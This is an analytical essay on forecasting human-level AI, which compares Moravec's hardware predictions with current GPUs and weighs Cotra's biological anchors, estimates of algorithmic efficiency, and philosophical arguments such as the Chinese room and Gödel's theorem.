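The cheapest fast processors on sale today are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed to draw images for games. NVIDIA's *Blackwell GeForce RTX 50 Series Opens New World of AI Computer Graphics* (2025) announced two for January 2025, the RTX 5090 at $1,999 and the RTX 5080 at $999.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists a graphics card with 21,760 cores running at up to 2.41 billion cycles per second. Each core can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, so the card's top speed is about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. Consumer prices in the United States have roughly doubled since 1998, so the card's $1,999 price is about equal to Moravec's $1,000. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, the card reached his target in the middle of the decade he predicted.

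Without the adjustment for inflation, hardware was slightly behind. Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Video Card* lists 10,752 cores running at 2.62 billion cycles per second for the $999 RTX 5080. That comes to 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, just over half the target.

NVIDIA advertises a much higher speed for the RTX 5090, 3,352 trillion "AI operations" per second. That is 32 times the figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 34 times Moravec's target. The difference comes from using shorter numbers, as short as 4 bits, which need smaller circuits. Such low precision is often enough for running neural networks, but no one knows whether it is enough for everything a brain does, so the 32-bit figure is safer.

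A GPU also can't run every program at its top speed. Moravec's MIPS measured general-purpose computers, which can follow a different instruction at every step. A GPU's thousands of cores have to perform the same operations on many numbers at once, and its memory has to supply those numbers fast enough. The RTX 5090's memory delivers about 1.8 trillion bytes per second, or 450 billion 32-bit numbers. To keep the cores busy, a program must perform about 230 operations on each number it fetches. A program that performed only one multiplication and one addition on each would run at less than 1 percent of the card's top speed.

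Moravec knew how large this difference could be, having rated Deep Blue 3,000 times faster at chess than at anything else. He thought that a universal machine might need ten or more times the resources of a specialized one. But he based his target on detecting edges and motion, which repeats a few operations at every point of an image, and GPUs do that kind of work very well. The comparison is therefore fair for the retina. Whether it is fair for the rest of the brain depends on how much of the brain's work is equally repetitive.

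The prices also exclude the computer that the card goes in. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which charts the same kind of price trend, notes that purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The RTX 5090 draws up to 575 watts, nearly thirty times as much as a brain. Running it continuously at that power would cost about $750 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so within three years the electricity would cost more than the card did.

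### How fast prices are falling

From 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2025 is nearly 18 doublings in 27 years, or one every 18 months. But GPUs alone have improved more slowly. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years across its whole dataset and every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Some of the gain since 1998 probably came from a one-time switch to GPUs, which are less flexible than the processors Moravec measured.

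More recent growth has been somewhat faster. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers spent on them. Performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (plausibly 1.4 to 2.3). It barely rose until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Three years of data with one large jump are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

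Epoch counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number, to compare chips that use different precisions. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought an average of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, again close to Moravec's target. These figures are averages, since the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and they rely on manufacturers' stated peak speeds.

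These trends can also give dates for other estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough. Starting from the RTX 5090, about $2,000 would buy that much between 2031 and 2033, depending on whether speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 or every 2.46 years. For 10²¹ FLOP/s, which he thought was very unlikely to fall short, the dates are about 2065 and 2082, so uncertainty about the trend alone changes the date by 17 years.

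### Memory

Moravec's forecast did much worse on memory. He estimated that the brain stores 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less, and the RTX 5080 has half of that. Closing the 5090's gap would take nearly 12 doublings, so even if memory on a card at this price doubled every two years, it would not match his figure until about 2048.

A general-purpose computer with Moravec's ratio of one megabyte of memory per million instructions per second (MIPS) can run through its whole memory in about a second. The RTX 5090, a more specialized machine, has only about a three-thousandth of a megabyte for each million operations per second.

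With the lower figures per synapse that Carlsmith collected, the brain would store 3 to 60 terabytes, and the card's memory would still be 100 to 2,000 times too small. Disks can hold this much far more cheaply, but reading from them is too slow for a program that needs all the data every second. Even at the speed of the card's own memory, reading 100 terabytes once would take nearly a minute.

How much this matters depends on the program. One that did the brain's work with much less stored knowledge could run on such a card, but one that needed a separate number for every synapse would have to be spread over hundreds or thousands of cards. In that case, matching the brain with $1,000 of hardware is still decades away, even though the processors are fast enough.

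### Forecasting from training compute

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 for a report on when human-level AI would arrive. She tried to predict when someone could afford enough training compute, rather than when a fast enough computer would be cheap.

Her exact target was "transformative AI", which she defined in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because this definition depends on AI's economic effects, transformative AI could arrive later than human-level AI if companies are slow to adopt it, or earlier if AI that falls short of people in some ways is enough to speed up growth that much.

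Nobody knows how much training such a system needs. Cotra made several biology-based guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability. The calculations below show where the numbers come from, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine can learn as efficiently as a person. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP.

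Three neural network anchors assume that training will be as inefficient as it was in 2020. Cotra's median estimate was that a model the size of the brain would then need about 22 trillion examples, according to a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The computation required also depends on how long the model has to act before it gets feedback. A model learning to predict the next word of a text needs about a second of experience, while one learning to manage a project might have to work for months.

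In Cotra's short version, each example takes between one second and about 17 minutes, with a midpoint of 32 seconds. Multiplying 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by 22 trillion examples and by 32 seconds gives 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or roughly 10³⁰. Examples in the medium version are about 1,000 times longer, around nine hours at the midpoint, which raises the total to roughly 10³³ FLOP. In the long version they are another 1,000 times longer, about a year, and the total is roughly 10³⁶ FLOP.

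The genome anchor assumes that the model needs only about as many adjustable numbers as human DNA has bytes of information, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Each training example is still long, so the total is again about 10³³ FLOP.

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals that lived while evolution was producing the human brain. Cotra put this at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, gives 10⁴⁵, 10,000 times higher. Most of the total comes from nematodes, tiny worms that exist in vast numbers.

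Cotra assigned 90 percent of her probability to the anchors combined, and the other 10 percent to the possibility that all of them were much too low.

### From training compute to a median year

Cotra then estimated how much training compute a developer could afford each year. She assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the amount would double every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of a large economy's output. Better algorithms would also halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

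These assumptions imply a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, since $1 billion would buy 10²⁶ FLOP at 2020 prices and the amount of computation per dollar would double twice by then. Repeating the calculation for later years shows when each anchor becomes affordable. Weighting the anchors by their probabilities then gives the chance of transformative AI by each year, and Cotra's median was 2050.

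In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her median was now 18 years away, down from 30 years away in 2020.

Her main reason was that she had lowered the standard an AI system had to meet. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do nearly all the work of a remote employee, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. Because AI research involves a lot of programming, which a model can practice in short tasks with quick feedback, the anchors that require less computation became more plausible. She also found that a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had estimated.

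Readers found it odd that the new numbers put the chance of transformative AI arriving at almost 4 percent a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 percent a year in the following decade. Cotra explained that spending on training was rising quickly from a low level and could not keep doing so. If the boom did not produce transformative AI, computing power would grow more slowly afterward, and so would the cumulative chance of success.

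### The trick that never works

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, criticized Cotra's report in an essay that called biological forecasting "the trick that never works". He cited its record of failed forecasts, beginning with Moravec's date of 2010. He also doubted that the amount of computation in a brain is any guide to how much an AI needs, since the two may work in entirely different ways. He expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant long before anyone could afford to train a model by brute force.

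The record is mixed. Moravec's 2010 date for AGI was wrong, but his 1998 forecast for processor speed has held up well. The AI Futures Project reports that Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, both predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Those dates have not passed, and many forecasters now consider them plausible. With so few forecasts, and some of them still open, we can't tell from the record whether the method works.

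Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he had called it the most informative forecast he knew of. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but argued that the method was useful for putting limits on the date rather than finding the exact year. This more modest claim is easier to defend. If developers will be able, within a few decades, to afford the amount of computation in even the larger anchors, it is hard to be confident that AI is centuries away.

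*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the 2026 retrospective, questions the reasoning behind such a limit. It compares Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. Random errors partly cancel out, so if five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the product will typically be off by less than a factor of five. But if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer, the product is meaningless. The essay considers the evolution anchor a clear example of such a guess, because the amount of computing worms did has no bearing on how humans evolved. It argues that if Cotra's way of generating anchors could produce that one, readers should distrust the others too.

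The retrospective responds that the extreme anchors hardly affect the result. The highest and lowest cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain trained on tasks lasting hours to days, gives almost the same date. But the objection was about whether that remaining anchor is right, and this comparison doesn't show that it is.

Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, thought the forecast rested mostly on the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, even the most expensive anchor will eventually become affordable. He also said briefly that the forecast of algorithmic progress was weak. Cotra had said so herself. She had spent less time on it than on any other input, and had based it mainly on one study of programs that classify images.

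### Which inputs held

Cotra's forecast underestimated progress in algorithms. According to the retrospective, she came close on spending and the price of computing, even though both have changed a lot since 2020. But she expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and in Epoch's data the figure was about 200 percent. With all three factors combined, "effective compute", or computation adjusted for better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 her forecast implied.

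In 2022, a commenter on Cotra's update asked why she still assumed that efficiency would double every two and a half years when the study she relied on had found that it doubled every 16 months. She had deliberately used a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative model than on a narrow benchmark.

Most of the retrospective's numbers come from *Takeoff speeds update*, John Crox's 2025 reworking of Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson had extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research, and his model predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040. Crox used Epoch's figures and found that effective compute had grown about twelvefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. His update moved the date to around 2030.

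Astral Codex Ten presents this as evidence that correcting the growth rates would have made the old forecast nearly right. But in Crox's own breakdown, the new growth rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2028 in his central case, he also had to reduce the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000. The growth rates come from measurements, but he based this reduction on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and he acknowledged that such a figure is hard to ground in data.

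The retrospective also argues that Yudkowsky's predicted change of method has not happened, because AI has improved mainly through larger training runs and gradual progress in algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counters that test-time compute, which lets a model do much more computation while it works on an answer, was such a change. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than about ten times as much as GPT-4 and still improved a great deal. A commenter on the essay replied that test-time compute gave a one-time gain of about two years, since long computations soon cost more than hiring a person.

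Both sides agree that Cotra's dates were too late. Yudkowsky had expected AI sooner than she did, because existing methods might succeed quickly or researchers might find better ones. So far the first seems closer to what has happened. He was right about the direction of the error, but his reasons for distrusting the anchors remain untested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, concluded that Cotra's forecast looked more certain than it was because she had used single values for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when she should have given ranges. Her forecast gave less than a 10 percent chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now favor.

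### The anchors and actual training runs

Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is consistent with the 4 × 10²⁶ that Cotra's assumptions imply for that year. If current trends continue, Epoch projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

The table compares each anchor with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column accounts for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, the same run in 2025 achieved as much as 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have with 2020 methods. The dates assume that effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year after 2025.

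| Anchor | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²⁶ FLOP | Date reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 100 times less | Already passed |
| Neural network, short | 10³⁰ | 10,000 times more | 2026 |
| Neural network, medium | 10³³ | 10 million times more | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10 million times more | 2029 |
| Neural network, long | 10³⁶ | 10 billion times more | 2032 |
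| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁵ times more | 2037 |

The lifetime anchor has clearly failed as an estimate of how much computation is enough. GPT-3 used about a third of it in 2020, and later models have exceeded it by a factor of 100 without making the economy grow ten times faster. Current methods evidently learn much less from each operation than a person does. By this arithmetic, the date implied by the short neural network anchor is about now. According to the retrospective, that anchor is ruled out as well, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and this has not been transformative.

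The remaining dates are close together, even though the anchors differ by a factor of up to 100 million. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, each extra power of ten adds less than a year, so the choice of anchor matters less than Cotra's critics expected and an error in the growth rate matters a lot. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, it would reach the medium anchor in 2033 and the evolution anchor in 2047.

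The dates after 2030 are probably too early. Crox estimates that training compute can keep growing at its current pace only until about then. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for its next model, and about as much again to offer the model to customers. He thinks they would do so only if AGI already seemed very close. Algorithms might keep improving without that money, but at three-fold a year, each tenfold gain would take more than twice as long as before.

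## Whether AI performance follows computing power

All of these dates assume that more computing power leads to better AI. In the field's first fifty years, computers became vastly faster, yet by Moravec's own account they had barely matched the mental abilities of insects. He argued that this was because AI researchers had received almost none of the extra speed.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec, computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. AI laboratories started with some of the largest computers of their day. They bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones as funding shrank and the number of research groups grew.

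| Period | Typical computer for AI | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

By 1990 researchers had no reason to buy cheaper computers, so the speed of their machines began to rise. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, roughly doubling every year. Programs that could read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles appeared in the same few years. If AI depends on the computing power available to its programs, the field had been stalled for thirty years, and its slow start is a poor guide to its later pace.

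A shortage of ideas could also explain why AI researchers stayed at 1 MIPS for decades, since researchers who don't know how to use a faster computer have little reason to pay for one. Moravec admitted that some of them stayed there out of habit, or because they thought the early machines should have been powerful enough. He therefore needed evidence that programs improved with more computing power.

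### Vision, speech and chess

In Moravec's own field, robot vision, programs running at 1 MIPS could track a white line or spot. At 10 MIPS they could follow patches of gray, as guided bombs do, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Finding objects in a cluttered scene took about an hour on a 10 MIPS computer, so he estimated that doing it in a few seconds would require 10,000 MIPS.

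Other fields showed a similar pattern. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which recognized several thousand words from any English speaker, on a 15 MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of extra signal-processing circuits. In 1996, the program EQP proved a mathematical conjecture that had been open for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. At 1 MIPS, the same run would have taken nearly five years.

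But the methods changed along with the machines. The best 1 MIPS vision programs were written by hand, while programs at 100 MIPS set many of their own parameters by learning from examples. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Moravec attributed this shift to better hardware, and he was partly right, because learning takes a lot of computation. But because programs and computers improved together, the record can't show how much each contributed.

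Chess is a better test because it never went through the 1 MIPS period. IBM, Cray and other manufacturers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. On Moravec's chart, the rating of the best programs rose steadily from 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a machine could examine doubled about 23 times, a ten-millionfold increase. If the extra searching explained the whole improvement, each doubling would have added about 80 points. Performance followed hardware only in the sense that each doubling brought an equal gain, so steady progress required exponential growth in speed.

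Speed contributed less to the progress of computer chess than it appears, since Moravec also credited a handful of good ideas, stored libraries of openings and endings, and better ways of scoring positions. How far a given amount of computing goes also depends on the task. Checkers is a simpler game than chess, and in 1958 the IBM 704 ran both a chess program by Alex Bernstein that played "atrociously" and a checkers program by Arthur Samuel that learned from experience and beat a Connecticut champion.

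### Which researchers, and which fields

In March 1998, Hanson asked whether progress in AI was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the best-equipped researcher's. If it depended on the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up by dismissing most of its researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. This suggestion led to Moravec's model of 1,000 researchers. If it depended on the best-equipped researcher's, the speed of a typical workstation was irrelevant, and Moravec had to show what the best machines in AI had been between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

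Moravec tried one himself in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company that made it. He attempted to run his robot-mapping program on 4,096 processors in half a dozen different ways, but they exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation provided 20. Other laboratories had the same trouble and hardly used theirs. Special-purpose vision computers typically took five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

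Moravec's answer is convincing about the Connection Machine and explains why a computer that was powerful in theory might not have helped. It doesn't establish how much computing power the best-equipped AI researchers had in the 1960s and 1970s. He also said that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more computing power was unnecessary, so some of the shortage was a choice.

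Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they expected slow computers to limit progress there. They chose problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. Progress in the fields most sensitive to computer speed could not show that the other fields would also advance faster.

Moravec replied that these researchers had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would help anyone acquire that much knowledge. Moravec gave no direct answer, but agreed that larger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would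 pay for it.

The evidence available in 1998 supported Hanson. Language models have since made Moravec's position look more plausible, because they acquire knowledge by processing enormous amounts of text, and more computing power lets them acquire more of it. But someone still has to find and prepare the text, which faster processors do not supply.

Duch was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. The Fifth Generation project, Japan's large AI program of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, "and not much came out of it". He called speed "just one necessary condition" and said the other was the right structure, including ways of representing complicated knowledge, time and space. For chess, the right structure was a fairly simple search through possible moves. He expected Go to be much harder, and everyday thinking harder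 still.

Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while AI programs had been running on a hundred-millionth of the computing power he estimated for a person. This is a good reason to think no program could have reached human level on a 1 MIPS computer. But Duch had already accepted that speed was necessary and was asking whether it would be enough, which the comparison with a mouse doesn't show.

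### Old programs on new computers

A more direct way to separate the effects of hardware and ideas is to run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes such an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. Better algorithms and better hardware had contributed about equally over roughly twenty years. Solvers from 2019 running on hardware from about 1999 solved roughly as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s did on 2019 hardware.

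The relative contributions of algorithms and hardware differ greatly from one kind of problem to another. In linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources, algorithms became 9 times faster between about 2001 and 2020, while hardware became 20 times faster. When some of the quantities had to be whole numbers, algorithms became 50 times faster. Sherry and Thompson studied more than 100 families of algorithms and found that between 30 and 43 percent had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size. Many others had hardly improved.

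Hernandez and Brown found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits and, without making it larger, used modern training techniques to cut its errors by 60 percent. Researchers in 1989 therefore lacked useful ideas as well as computing power, though some of those ideas might have been hard to discover with the computers they had.

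### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less computation it takes, over time, to reach the same level of performance. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated it from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started with a formula for how a model's errors in predicting text depend on its size *N*, the number of adjustable numbers in it, and on the amount of training text *D*:

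error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to data. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors, and found the factors that best fit the published results. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the product of the two factors gives the yearly gain. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold gain each year.

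From 2014 to 2023, a gain of this size would add up to about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and data sets, and the rest to algorithms. For language models up to 2023, then, Moravec was largely right that computing power determined how fast performance improved.

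An experiment makes the calculation easier to follow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small language models using publicly known designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025, combined with public collections of text from the same years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests. Suppose a model with the 2019 design and text reaches a certain score after 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. Their results imply that a model with the 2025 design and text would reach the same score after about 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The yearly gain and the halving time follow from those two numbers:

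- total gain: 10¹⁹ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 15
- gain per year over six years: 15^(1/6) ≈ 1.57
- halving time: 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.57 ≈ 18 months

Changing only the text gave a 12-fold gain, and changing only the design and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain. The product of the two, 44, is about three times the gain from changing both, so studies that combine separately measured improvements can exaggerate the total. The larger gain came from data, which is neither hardware nor an algorithm in the usual sense, as people collected more text and got better at filtering it. Patel and Han warn that this may matter less for large models, which can learn from plenty of mediocre text without losing much.

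### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists central estimates from about 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with uncertainty ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The lowest figures come from experiments, including those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025).

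The high estimates mostly come from finding newer models that perform as well as older ones with less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable" because there were so few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. That pair alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, which compounds to an implausible 244-million-fold (5¹²) every year.

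*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a measure closer to practical work, the task horizon. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defines this as the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The paper calculated how fast effective compute would have to grow to explain the growth in task horizons, then subtracted the growth in actual training compute, which left about 3.5-fold a year. It estimated how strongly task horizons respond to compute from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

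| Estimate | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with small models | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated to training runs of 2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Statistical fit to published models | 2.8-fold |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Growth in task horizon minus growth in training compute | 3.5-fold |
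| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Comparing models of equal ability | 10-fold |
| Epoch AI | Author's judgment of the evidence | 10-fold |

Some of these differences come from what each study counts. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10-fold on some tests, although they cost more to run. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

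Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three figures implying halving times of 6 to 8 months match by coincidence. Two concern the computation needed to train a model. The third is based on the falling price of using a model, which the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

Even the estimate by Ho and colleagues could be far too high. They assume that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If the companies with the most computing power also have the best algorithms, their formula can't reliably separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

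Whether hardware or software has mattered more depends on the estimate of efficiency growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, hardware and spending account for about 60 percent of the doublings in effective compute. If it grows tenfold, they account for about 40 percent.

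### Gains that appear only at large scale

A deeper problem with dividing the credit is that an algorithm's value can depend on how much computing power it gets. To find out where the 22,000-fold gain had come from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the improved components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

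They then compared LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language models before 2017, and most now use the transformer, which replaced it. As training compute *C* increased, the avoidable part of the error fell in proportion to *C*^−0.067 for the LSTM and *C*^−0.093 for the transformer. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

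The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level that took more training. Extrapolating to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and training text multiplied the savings by 3.7, a factor that also depends on scale. All the other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Two ideas therefore account for most of the progress, and their gains were this large only because training runs had become so large.

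Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results to training runs that used about 100,000 times more compute than the largest LSTMs in the experiments, which used around 10¹⁷ FLOP. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They may also have underestimated the effect of scale, because they gave mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, a constant twofold advantage. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that found advantages of 7-fold and 20-fold, growing with compute.

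If they are right about scale, algorithmic progress has no single rate. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year and invented nothing new, its efficiency would grow by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM but, under the same twofold assumption, wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Using an earlier version of the experiments, Forethought calculated that the halving time is about 7 months when training runs grow as they did historically and about 13 months when every run stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the progress in the second case still comes from the switch to transformers.

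Scale can't explain all of AI's progress. Epoch AI points out that AI improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data played a large part. Still, the experiments strengthen Moravec's case in a way he did not anticipate. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which older designs, including the LSTM, were more efficient than the transformer at small scales, so researchers with slow computers could have tried the transformer and reasonably rejected it. This dependence on scale also matters for forecasts in which spending on hardware levels off after 2030 while algorithms continue to improve threefold a year. If most of the improvement in algorithms came from larger training runs, it would slow down too.

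## The view that general AI will never be achieved

More computing power and better algorithms can bring human-level AI closer only if some program is capable of it and someone is able to find that program. People who think AI will never match humans deny one or the other. Some who sound just as pessimistic deny neither, because four different claims often go under the same heading:

- No computer could match human intelligence, whatever its speed and whatever its program.
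- A computer could match it, but producing one would take more knowledge or effort than anyone will ever have.
- The methods that AI researchers use today won't produce it, though other methods might.
- A machine could do everything a person can do and still not have a mind.

Only the first two views imply that human-level AI will never arrive. A researcher who distrusts today's methods may still expect success soon after someone finds better ones.

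The Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known argument that a machine could perform like a person without having a mind. Searle, a philosopher, imagined himself in a closed room, using an English rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer running a program does the same thing he does in the room. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Either way, the argument can't show that human-level AI is impossible, since it assumes a program that answers as well as a native speaker.

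### Gödel's theorem

The most ambitious argument against thinking computers comes from mathematical logic. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules that can handle ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. (A consistent system never proves a contradiction.) He constructed a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, so the sentence is true.

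The philosopher J. R. Lucas used this result against the idea of a mechanical mind in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it runs:

1. A computer that proves theorems of arithmetic works as a system of axioms and mechanical rules.
2. If the system is consistent, there is a true sentence that the computer can't prove.
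3. A human mathematician can see that this sentence is true.
4. Therefore the mathematician's mind is not equivalent to that computer or, by the same reasoning, to any other.

One argument for this view is that machines have limits that human minds don't. Alan Turing answered an early version of it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He had proved that for any given machine there are questions it can't answer correctly, but he pointed out that nobody had shown the human intellect to be free of similar limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. A person who answers a question that one machine gets wrong has also outdone only that machine, since a different one may be able to answer it.

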